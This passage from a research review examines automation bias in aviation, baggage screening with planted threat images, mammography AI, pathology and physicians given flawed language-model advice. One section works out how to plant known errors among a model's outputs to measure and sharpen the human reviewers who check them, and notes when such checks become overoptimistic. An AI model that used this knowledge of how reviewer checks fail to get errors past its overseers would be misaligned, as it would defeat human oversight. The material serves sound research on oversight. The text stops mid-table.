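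Manzey and colleagues report that the share of students who followed a wrong diagnosis ranged from 21% to 75% (rounded up from 74%) across the earlier Berlin experiments. Each experiment had about two dozen students, so the individual figures are rough, but the gap is too wide to be chance alone. Some students in the experiment with the 21% rate had met wrong diagnoses in training, which may explain part of the gap. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that training cannot prevent automation bias. The later results are compatible with this if "prevent" means "eliminate", since two of the 44 students who had already met a wrong diagnosis still followed another.

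### Whether more automation makes the bias worse

People may check less when an aid does more of the work. The clearest support comes from *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001), in which 27 commercial pilots each flew 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator that reproduced the shaking that ice on an aircraft can cause. Eight approaches had ice on the wings, eight had ice on the tailplane (the small horizontal wing at the back), and four had no ice. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that showed how to respond.

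Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), who were developing the icing system that the displays were intended for, report that the information was right 70% of the time. Pilots stalled in 30% of cases without an aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information. Those with inaccurate information often followed the display even though the aircraft's movement contradicted it. If these rates applied to every encounter, pilots using an aid that was right 70% of the time would stall in about 39% of them, compared with 30% without an aid. The aid would have to be right about 83% of the time to break even, assuming that pilots treated a more reliable aid in the same way.

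Wrong information did the most harm when it came from the command display or when the kind of icing was unfamiliar. Sarter and Schroeder therefore suggest that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues make an exception for urgent problems such as a stall, where a command display may be better because the pilot has to act at once, even if the action is sometimes wrong. Manzey and colleagues cite a similar result from Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007), who studied command-and-control decisions and found that wrong advice reduced accuracy most when the aid recommended a specific best option.

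In the Berlin experiment, by contrast, the number of students who followed the wrong diagnosis did not depend significantly on the degree of automation. This is weak evidence of no effect, because with 14 students in each group, even ten errors in one group and five in another would have narrowly missed statistical significance. The most automated aid did affect checking on the most complex faults, where students who had it usually opened the readings but tended to skip the test adjustments. They also sent the correct repair order after 21 seconds on average, compared with 28 for the other two groups.

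Lorenz, Di Nocera and colleagues (2002), in *Automated fault-management in a simulated spaceflight micro-world*, found the opposite pattern using essentially the same task. Their most automated aid carried out the repair unless the operator vetoed it. Operators with this aid spent more time checking diagnoses, apparently because they no longer had to carry out the repair themselves. They also coped better when the automation failed completely. But this aid always waited a fixed time for a veto, so operators gained nothing by accepting a diagnosis quickly. In the later Berlin experiment, the aid started work only when the student confirmed, so each extra check delayed the repair.

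The studies also automated different steps. All three Berlin aids gave the same diagnosis, and the more automated ones only did more of the work that followed. In the icing study, the status display left pilots to work out the response, while the command display gave it to them. A pilot who has to work out the response from the displayed location of the ice has another chance to notice that this location does not fit how the aircraft is behaving. More automation may therefore do most harm when it replaces reasoning that could expose an error, though none of these experiments tested this directly.

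Automating the later steps can still weaken people's manual skills. When the Berlin students went back to working by hand, those who had used the most automated aid kept the oxygen level within its limits slightly less well than at the start, while those with the other two aids had improved considerably. All three groups diagnosed faults faster than before. Manzey and colleagues recommend a medium degree of automation, such as the aid that listed actions for students to carry out. Half of the students with that aid followed the wrong diagnosis, so the argument for it is that people keep their manual skills, not that they catch errors.

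## Airport baggage screening: planting threats to keep inspectors looking

In the Berlin experiment, students who had seen one wrong diagnosis were less likely to accept another. Airports try to produce a similar effect continuously. Baggage screeners almost never see a real bomb or gun in their X-ray images, and people are more likely to miss something they are searching for when it is rare. Many airports therefore use software that inserts pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices.

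### Why people miss rare targets

Psychologists call the problem the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), using pictures somewhat like X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. The researchers proposed that people who keep correctly answering "nothing here" search for less and less time, until they stop before they would normally have found the target.

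Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, argued that people often see the target but press the wrong button out of habit. They had 20 young adults look for tools among other objects in 1,400 pictures. Half the participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Pictures containing a tool | Missed, no correction allowed | Missed, before corrections | Missed, after corrections |
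|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

Fleck and Mitroff concluded that correction removes the effect. But misses still rose from 4% to 10% as tools became rarer, and with only ten people in the group, a real increase of that size could easily fail to reach statistical significance.

Hasty button presses also explain less when the search is harder. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cite work on difficult searches in which neither correcting answers nor confirming them reduced the low-prevalence effect. This may be because searchers often never look at the targets they miss. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tracked the eyes of 32 students as they searched for two rare letters among similar shapes. In the ordinary part of the experiment, the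 students missed 32% of the targets, and in more than half of those cases they had never looked at the target, so an undo button could not have helped. It may still be a simple safeguard for people who approve an item every few seconds, such as airport screeners, who spend only three to five seconds on a bag.

A screener's catch rate depends partly on sensitivity, the ability to tell a weapon from a harmless object, and partly on how much evidence the screener wants before raising an alarm. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence, but their sensitivity did not change consistently. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts in the evidence demanded, so the average shift may be too high. If rarity mainly makes people reluctant to report a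 target, a remedy that reduces this reluctance will tend to produce more false alarms as well as more catches.

The prevalence effect also seems to apply to each type of target separately. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players in a search game with 78 prohibited items found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

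### How threat image projection works

Airports call their system threat image projection. It works like this:

1. The software picks a small share of bags, usually 1% to 4%, and projects a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun, knife or other threat onto each one at a random position.
2. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button.
3. The system records a hit or a miss for each planted threat and immediately tells the screener the result. If the screener does not respond in time, a message reports the miss.
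4. After a hit, the screener inspects the bag again without the planted image. If the screener raised an alarm and the software had planted nothing, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosives.

Planting threats measures each screener's catch rate, makes threats seem more common, and provides feedback that screeners would otherwise rarely get. In *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) describe messages that follow planted threats and alarms, so a screener who passes an ordinary bag sees none. This selectivity is probably an advantage, because Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every picture, which mostly confirms that there was nothing to find, made people even more reluctant to report rare targets.

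### What the scores measure

The largest study of these scores, *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025), analysed about 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years.

Some planted threats are much easier to spot than others, so a screener's score depends partly on luck. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.7 for a first indication and at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences, such as compulsory retraining. In the first half-year, a screener had to be shown 93 planted threats to reach 0.7 and 159 to reach 0.8. By the last half-year, this had risen to 189 and 324, and 82% of screeners had been shown fewer than 324.

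The scores had become less informative because nearly all screeners were doing well. They may have improved, or they may have come to recognise the images, and either explanation fits the data. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images a year, but its two libraries held only about 1,000 each, and the average screener saw 345 planted threats every six months.

Buser and colleagues checked whether the scores predicted detection of real objects by comparing them with results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security in their baggage. Screeners found 79% of these items. The odds of passing a covert test rose by nearly half for each standard deviation increase in a screener's score on planted threats. The scores therefore help distinguish stronger screeners from weaker ones, but they overstate how many real threats a screener would find,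 because screeners caught a larger share of the planted threats than of the items in the covert tests.

One possible reason is that planted images can look artificial. A bomb may lie at an odd angle to everything else in the tray, or seem to pass through the heel of a shoe. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) tested 83 screeners on 600 images from an airport. Odd angles, which affected about one image in six, made threats easier to find, but impossible positions did not. The researchers estimated that without the odd angles, the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%. This estimate depends on their statistical model, because they did not alter the images experimentally. Excluding simple bags, which a terrorist would presumably avoid, had a larger effect, lowering the detection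 rate by about ten percentage points.

The scores also leave out false alarms. The system at Buser's airport counted how many ordinary bags each screener rejected, but many of those contained oversized liquids or laptops that passengers should have taken out. A screener could therefore raise their score by rejecting more bags, and the airport would have trouble telling this from better detection.

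### Whether planting improves detection

Buser and colleagues could not test whether planted threats make screeners better at finding real ones, because all the screeners in their study worked with a system that plants them. Becker and colleagues cite earlier research by Catchpole and others in which detection rose at airports that adopted the system, compared with airports that did not, but airports that adopt it may also differ in other ways, such as training. The US government classifies its performance data, which makes the question harder to settle.

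Laboratory experiments give clearer evidence that planting can raise catch rates. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for the low-prevalence effect, including slower responses and a second searcher. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only short bursts of pictures with frequent targets and feedback increased detection, and that they also increased false alarms. Chen and Howe report that sensitivity stayed about the same in that experiment but improved in two later studies of bursts, one on baggage screeners and one on screening for cervical cancer. They note that the effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen pictures.

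Becker and colleagues found that planted targets worked just as well when spread through the task. In their first experiment, they added 50 displays with planted targets to a series of 250, raising the share with a target from 10% to 25%. Students caught more of the ordinary targets, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

The benefit depended on what the researchers planted. When students searched for a T or an O and the researchers planted only one of the letters, students became no better at finding the other. In a later experiment with 81 students, one letter made up 80% of the planted targets, and its catch rate rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. The other letter's catch rate rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which was not statistically significant. Eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter planted most often. Similarly, experiencing missed alarms did not protect Bahner's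 trainees against wrong diagnoses.

In the same experiment, planted targets improved detection of the more common letter even when students received no feedback, so making targets seem more frequent was enough to help. Students who received feedback caught more targets overall (75.1% against 68.0%), but this gap was not significantly different in the part of the experiment without planted targets, so some of it may reflect differences between the two groups of students.

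Chen and Howe got less encouraging results when they compared two ways of reading simulated mammograms, each using the same number of readings. In one, two people read every image, and 4% of the images contained a target. In the other, one person read each image, and planted targets raised the share to 44%. In both, further readers reviewed some of the decisions. Planting increased both hits and false alarms, with no convincing gain in sensitivity (the ability to tell images with targets from those without). In an earlier version that used letters instead of mammograms, people given planted targets also took longer to decide that an image was clear, at 22.8 seconds compared with 13.5. Only seven pairs of people did the initial double reading in each experiment, so a modest gain in sensitivity could have gone unnoticed.

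False alarms probably rose here and not in Becker's experiments because the targets were harder to tell from harmless shapes. It is easier to mistake a blurred disc for a sharp one than a T for an L. Planting should therefore cause fewer false alarms when a reviewer can settle doubts by checking a source document than when the reviewer has to judge whether, say, a summary is misleading.

### Planting errors among a model's outputs

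Suppose a reviewer checks 2,000 model outputs a week, of which 10 are wrong. The company adds 40 outputs with known errors. The reviewer now checks 2,040 outputs, of which 50 are wrong, so the apparent error rate rises from 0.5% to about 2.5%.

The company can also use the planted errors to estimate the catch rate. If the true catch rate is c and the company knows about n errors, the standard error of the estimate is √(c(1−c)/n). At a catch rate of 80%, the standard error is 12.6 percentage points for 10 errors and 6.3 for 40. The table gives approximate 95% confidence intervals.

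| Errors known to the company | Caught | Plausible range for the catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 real errors, if an audit found them all | 8 | 49% to 94% |
| 40 planted errors, one week | 32 | 65% to 90% |
| 160 planted errors, four weeks | 128 | 73% to 85% |

Planted errors let the company estimate how many real errors got through without checking all 2,000 outputs again. If the reviewer catches 80% of the planted errors and 8 real ones, there were probably about 10 real errors, of which about 2 got through. Rechecking a random 200 of the approved outputs would not help much, because if the reviewer missed two errors, the sample would have only about a one-in-five chance of containing either.

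That estimate is too optimistic if the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones. If the reviewer catches 80% of the planted errors but only 60% of the real ones, the reviewer will log six real catches. The company will infer that one or two errors escaped, when four did. It can reduce this problem by planting copies of errors that earlier reviewers missed. Buser and colleagues similarly recommend replacing the easiest images when the average catch rate approaches 90%.

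Planting 40 errors may help the company's measurements more than the reviewer's attention. Errors are still rare at a rate of 2.5%, and Fleck and Mitroff's participants missed 31% of targets at 2% when they could not correct themselves. To raise the apparent rate to 10%, the company would have to plant about 211 errors a week. If the 40 errors cover eight types, the reviewer sees only five of each, or 0.25% of outputs, and planting misread amounts may not help the reviewer notice invented supplier names.

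The company also has to count false alarms. Suppose planting raises the catch rate for real errors from 60% to 80%, but the reviewer wrongly rejects 3% of correct outputs instead of 1%. The reviewer catches two more errors a week and raises about 40 more false alarms, or 20 for each extra error caught. The company also pays for the time spent on the planted outputs, so planting is worthwhile if an escaped error costs well over 20 times as much as a needless second look.

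Before the handoff, the company has to remove any planted errors that the reviewer approved, so it needs to label them in a way that the reviewer cannot see.

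## Breast-cancer screening: when the reader sees the AI's opinion

Radiologists who screen for breast cancer, like baggage screeners, search hundreds of images a week for something rarely there, and that rarity makes it easier to miss. Traditionally, two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray) as a safeguard.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes how breast-cancer screening works in Germany. Two radiologists independently read four images of each woman, two of each breast. If either sees something suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist in a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Of every 1,000 women in the study, about 118 had their images discussed this way, 42 were recalled, 10 had a biopsy and 6 had cancer.

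A screening programme can use AI as an independent reader, whose output the radiologist does not see, or as an aid that the radiologist consults while reading the images. An aid can point out a cancer that the radiologist would have overlooked, but it can also lead the radiologist to dismiss one they would otherwise have flagged.

### Cancers that the computer left unmarked

Computer-aided detection (CAD), which dates from the 1990s, marks suspicious areas on a mammogram and leaves the radiologist to judge them. In an early evaluation, the R2 ImageChecker system marked about 90% of cancers, but it also placed an average of two marks on each woman's images, so most marks were false alarms. In a British trial, 50 professionals read 180 cases with and without CAD. On average, it had no significant effect on how many cancers they recalled or how many healthy women they cleared.

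Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, studied what happened when CAD missed a cancer. They gave 20 readers from the trial a new set of 60 cases, including 30 cancers. CAD had correctly marked only 10 of the cancers. The readers recalled so few of the cancers that the researchers asked 19 other readers to judge the same cases without CAD.

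| CAD's output | Cancers | Recalled by readers with CAD | Recalled by readers without CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other areas | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing | 9 | 21% | 46% |

Six of the cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram. Excluding those six, readers recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers with CAD and 54% without it.

The researchers did not assign readers to the two groups at random, and the group without CAD recalled more cases of every kind, including 14% of the healthy women compared with 10% in the group with CAD. Those readers may have been more willing to recall. This probably explains only part of the gap, since the gap was much wider for unmarked cancers than for correctly marked ones.

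Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers either searched unmarked images less thoroughly or noticed something suspicious and dismissed it because CAD had not marked it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) calls these weak and strong automation bias.

The readers had some reason to find an unmarked image reassuring. Each set of 60 cases in the earlier trial had contained only one or two unmarked cancers, whereas this set had nine. Ten of the 20 readers later completed a questionnaire. Four thought CAD had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful than before.

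A later analysis of the British trial suggests that its average result combined cases where CAD helped readers with cases where it hindered them. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) estimated that CAD raised the 44 less accurate readers' recall rate for the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points. It lowered the six most accurate readers' rate for the 15 harder cancers by 14.5 points, or about two cancers per reader. The analysis was exploratory, and the researchers chose the groups after seeing the data. Readers who did unusually well without CAD would also tend to do worse with it by chance alone, though Povyakalo and colleagues do not think this had much influence.

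### Wrong suggestions from newer systems

Newer AI systems can rate a whole examination instead of only marking areas. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had chosen the categories. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the system credibility. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

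| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly with right advice | Rated correctly with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the advice was right, so an employer who looked only at those cases would not learn which radiologists could catch an error. The table does not show how the radiologists would have done without advice. Some of their correct ratings may have come from the AI, and if so, the drop overstates the harm from wrong advice.

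A wrong category matters less if the patient still gets the right care, but a reader can also choose the right category and plan the wrong care. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee radiologists, those who had chosen the right category changed their plan for the patient to follow a wrong AI estimate in 19.4% of cases.

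According to the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch suggested showing users the probability of each output and making them feel accountable for their decisions. The experiment with airline pilots gives little support for the second idea, because imposing accountability had no significant effect on their errors.

A more recent experiment, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), used a commercial AI system and its real mistakes. Ten British screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 cases without AI and again with it six weeks later. Of the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, readers recalled a median of 71% without AI and 39% with it.

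But readers also did better on the 14 healthy women the AI had wrongly flagged, clearing 39% of them with AI and 21% without it. They can't have done this by following the AI. They may have become less willing to recall anyone in the second round, which would also explain part of the drop for the missed cancers.

Taib and colleagues also tracked the readers' eyes. When the AI had missed a cancer, readers fixed their gaze on 0.44 points per second with AI and 0.47 without it. This 6% fall seems too small to explain why they recalled so many fewer cancers, so some readers probably saw the cancer and dismissed it. However, the rate is an average over the whole image, so it does not show whether they looked at the cancer itself.

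AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the researchers advise manufacturers to reduce missed cancers without adding more marks. Readers took a median of 25 seconds when the AI showed no marks and 34 seconds when it showed four or more.

### Anchoring and time pressure in pathology

People can be swayed by an AI's answer without adopting it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) studied this by asking 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 microscope images of tissue, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. In each round, half the images each had a 10-second time limit. The AI was accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

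The researchers counted a case as automation bias if an expert's estimate moved from the correct to the wrong side of 25%, a threshold for one kind of DNA test, after the AI gave a wrong estimate. They counted any shift towards the AI's estimate as anchoring. Their statistical model predicted the final estimate by giving a weight of 0.55 to the expert's earlier estimate and 0.44 to the AI's. An expert who estimated 20% alone and then saw 40% from the AI would end up at roughly 29%, which is closer to the expert's own number but above the 25% threshold.

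Automation bias occurred in 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI, or 7%. The rate among wrong AI estimates must be higher, because the 560 include cases where the AI was right. In another 29 cases, the AI moved an expert from the wrong side of the threshold to the right one. The AI therefore caused more wrong reversals than right ones at the threshold that matters for treatment, even though it reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

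Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, with 19 cases in each condition. It did increase the weight on the AI's estimate, from 0.41 to 0.48. When automation bias occurred, the average error was 27.8 points with the time limit and 19.4 without it, but with so few cases this difference is only suggestive.

Experts could partly tell good advice from bad. They gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own had been, and 0.30 when it was further away. Experts with more years in the field relied on the AI less.

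The experiment probably overstates the AI's influence, because the experts never repeated the task without the AI. People often change their minds between readings, and readers in the British CAD trial made different decisions about the same case 28% of the time. An expert who looks again and gets closer to the truth will also tend to get closer to an accurate AI's answer, even without its influence. Some anchoring is also sensible, since averaging two independent estimates usually improves on either.

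### Screening programmes in which AI helped

The best evidence that AI can improve screening comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or to standard double reading. The AI gave each examination a risk score and marked suspicious findings. One radiologist read the lower-risk examinations and two read the higher-risk ones, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. This reduced the reading workload by 44%, which implies that nearly nine in ten examinations had only one reader.

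Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported that screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading. The cancer totals include both cancers found at screening and interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round or within two years. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer avoided a false alarm.

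There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Together with the detection percentages, these counts imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it. So screening with AI found about 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Without AI, most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed within two years. Finding them early may have helped many of the women, but some of the cancers might never have caused harm. AI also improved detection of invasive cancers, which can spread.

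One weakness of MASAI's design is that a cancer the AI scores too low gets only one reader instead of two, and the AI may not mark it for that reader. The trial's overall results show that the gains outweighed any cancers missed this way, but not how often such misses occurred.

The German PRAIM study by Eisemann and colleagues kept both radiologists. It covered 461,818 women at 12 sites, and radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI. The software tagged 57% of examinations as normal in the radiologist's worklist. It also identified 1.5% as highly suspicious, but showed an alert only if the radiologist had judged the examination normal. The alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

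Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers, though the other radiologist might have caught some of them. Nobody will know how many cancers were among the 1,156 rejected alerts until the researchers follow up the women. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and they recalled slightly fewer women with AI.

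The adjustment was necessary because some radiologists used the AI software to read the examinations tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest. The researchers ran several checks on their adjustment, but MASAI's random assignment still makes its comparison more trustworthy.

Radiologists saw the "normal" tag, unlike the alert, before they read the images. They spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. Among examinations that the AI had classified as normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 examinations in the AI group and 25 in 107,164 in the comparison group. At the comparison group's rate, those in the AI group would have found about 36, so the tag may have led them to miss around 16 cancers, far fewer than the 204 diagnosed after alerts.

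This estimate is fragile because the numbers are small and radiologists chose which examinations to read with AI. The AI group also recalled a slightly larger share of women whose examinations the AI had classified as normal (1.2% compared with 1.1%). If the tag had only made radiologists complacent, that share would probably have been smaller.

### AI as an independent reader

An AI cannot influence a radiologist's reading if the radiologist does not see its opinion. Both can still miss the same cancer, but each also catches some that the other misses. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Google's system detected 25% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings after a negative result, on mammograms from British screening services.

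When the AI and the radiologist disagree, the people who decide whether to recall a woman may trust the AI too little. In ScreenTrustCAD, a study of 54,991 women, consensus groups recalled 4.6% of women whom only the AI had flagged, compared with 14.2% of those whom only one radiologist had flagged. Yet 22% of the recalled women flagged only by the AI had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those flagged by only one radiologist, according to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*. The consensus groups may have dismissed some cancers, or they may have been good at picking out the few AI flags worth pursuing. Following up the women who were not recalled would help to show which.

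A British study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, used AI as an extra reader after the usual reading. Senior readers reviewed 1,345 cases the AI had flagged, recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers. They dismissed more than half of the flags after checking them against the women's earlier mammograms.

Replacing one of the two radiologists with AI also appears workable. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, using past examinations of 50,000 British women and having 22 readers settle the 8,732 cases that needed a further opinion. AI paired with one human reader performed no worse than two human readers, within a 5% margin, both at detecting cancer and at clearing healthy women. Because their decisions did not affect patients, the 22 readers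 may have weighed the AI's opinion differently than they would in a clinic.

### Why experiments find harm and programmes find benefit

The experiments by Dratsch, Taib and Alberdi measured what happens when the AI is wrong, while the screening studies measured the net effect over all women, so both results can be true. Suppose an AI marks 90% of cancers, and readers' detection of the other 10% falls by 32 percentage points, as it did in Taib's experiment. That lowers overall detection by 3.2 points. The AI still improves overall detection if it raises detection of the cancers it marks by more than about 3.6 points. In Taib's test set, where the AI missed 14 of 40 cancers, the gain would have to exceed 17 points.

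The existing data support this explanation, which researchers can test by separating the cases the AI got right from those it got wrong. Povyakalo's analysis found that the AI helped with easier cancers and hurt with harder ones in the same trial, and Rosbach's experts made some new errors even as their average accuracy improved. RSNA reported on a laboratory experiment in which 12 radiologists read 150 examinations, half of them with cancer, and were more accurate with AI than without it, so a laboratory setting does not by itself make AI look harmful.

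Another possible explanation is the order in which the radiologist and the AI give their opinions. Eisemann and colleagues argue that showing the alert after the radiologist's own reading limits automation bias. PRAIM cannot test this, because no group saw the same alerts before their own reading.

Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in Milan compared showing radiologists the AI's suggestion before and after they made their own judgement, as AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reported. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers shifted 30% of the AI's suggestions by one category without telling them. Radiologists followed the wrong suggestion in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%) when they saw it first. When they saw it after making their own judgement, they changed a correct answer to match it in 61 of 180 cases (33.9%). With so few readers, the experiment could have missed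 a moderate benefit from judging first, but doing so did not prevent the problem. Alberdi's readers had also been told to look at the images before CAD's output.

Heat maps showing which areas had influenced the AI seemed to help more than the order did. With them, the rates fell to 17.8% and 17.2%. But the radiologists used the heat maps in the last of three rounds with the same mammograms, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

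PRAIM's alerts may have worked well because they appeared only after a "normal" judgement, so they could raise a radiologist's suspicion but never lower it. Accepting a false alert might lead to an unnecessary discussion or recall, but not to a missed cancer. In the Milan experiment, the AI's opinion could contradict a correct judgement, whether that judgement was normal or suspicious. None of these studies tested whether this difference matters. To find out, researchers would have to let radiologists make their own judgement first, then show some of them only the alerts that add suspicion and others the AI's full opinion.

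## Physicians given wrong diagnostic advice

A radiologist can check a mark on a mammogram by looking at that spot again, but a language model that suggests a diagnosis also gives confidently written reasons, which the physician has to check against the patient's history, examination and laboratory results. In 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues in Pakistan ran a randomised trial, published in NEJM AI in 2026, to measure what happens when some of that advice is wrong.

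### Errors planted in ChatGPT's advice

The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in which 44 physicians each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate their output critically. They could consult GPT-4o's recommendations and conventional reference sources. Half the physicians received the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. According to the trial's registry entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors were subtle but intended to be identifiable by a trained doctor.

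The scoring covered more than the final answer. Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), an earlier registration, sets out the points for each case:

- Physicians list their top three diagnoses and earn one point for each plausible one.
- They give findings for and against each diagnosis, which earn one point if partly correct and two if completely correct.
- They name the most likely diagnosis, for one point if it is reasonable and two if it is the best answer.
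- They propose up to three next steps, again for one or two points.

Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from did the marking, and the researchers converted the points into a percentage.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
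| Accuracy of the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The adjusted differences come from a statistical model, which is why they exceed the simple gaps of 11.6 and 14.4 points.

These averages understate the effect of an error, because both groups had correct advice on three of the cases. If the groups did equally well on those three, the errors lowered the reasoning score by about 23 points and the accuracy of the top diagnosis by about 29 points on the other cases. Scores also varied more in the group that received errors, with a standard deviation of 30.5 points compared with 19.7. This could be because some physicians followed an error while others caught it or never opened the advice.

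Physicians could choose whether to open the advice, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. If physicians opened the advice on 70% of the flawed cases, and the errors affected only those who did, their reasoning scores fell by around 33 points on the flawed cases where they opened it.

The reasoning score does not measure how often a physician adopted the planted error, so it cannot be compared with the 65% of false directives that Skitka's students followed. The trial also cannot show whether the 20-hour course helped, since every participant had taken it.

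### Wrong advice or wrong information

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the trial shows the effect of wrong information in general, rather than automation bias. A physician who reads a mistaken laboratory result or a misleading referral letter will also tend to reach the wrong diagnosis. The trial can't distinguish the two effects, because both groups received advice from ChatGPT and no group received the same errors from another source.

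To test whether physicians are misled more by ChatGPT than by a colleague, researchers could give the same flawed text to one new group and the same correct text to another, both labelled as a colleague's opinion. If the errors lowered scores by 23 points under ChatGPT's name and by 20 under the colleague's, only three points would be due to the ChatGPT label. Qazi's team planned for 50 physicians to detect an eight-point difference between two groups. Detecting an eight-point difference between two effects, each of which is itself a difference between groups, would take about four times as many.

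Qazi's trial had no group without advice, so it can't show whether flawed advice leaves physicians worse off than none. Error-free advice may have raised the comparison group's scores, so part of the gap may be a lost benefit. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) included physicians who had only conventional resources, and found that access to a language model brought no significant improvement. That hints that most of the gap in Qazi's trial was harm, though the two trials used different physicians and cases.

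The best remedy depends on whether the physician deferred to a machine or believed a false statement, although the distinction makes no difference to the patient. If physicians would have believed the same errors from a colleague, lessons about automation bias address the wrong problem, and it would be more useful to have physicians check each claim in the advice against the patient's record.

### Answering before seeing the advice

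One way to make physicians think for themselves is to withhold the advice until they have committed to an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports the best-known evidence for this kind of cognitive forcing, from an online experiment with members of the public. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient on 75% of the questions and suggested replacing a different one on the rest.

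Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to click a button to see them, wait 30 seconds, or answer first and then decide whether to revise. The table shows participants' choices of which ingredient to remove on the questions the AI got wrong.

| | Followed the AI | Made another error | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown at once | 64% | 27% | 8% |
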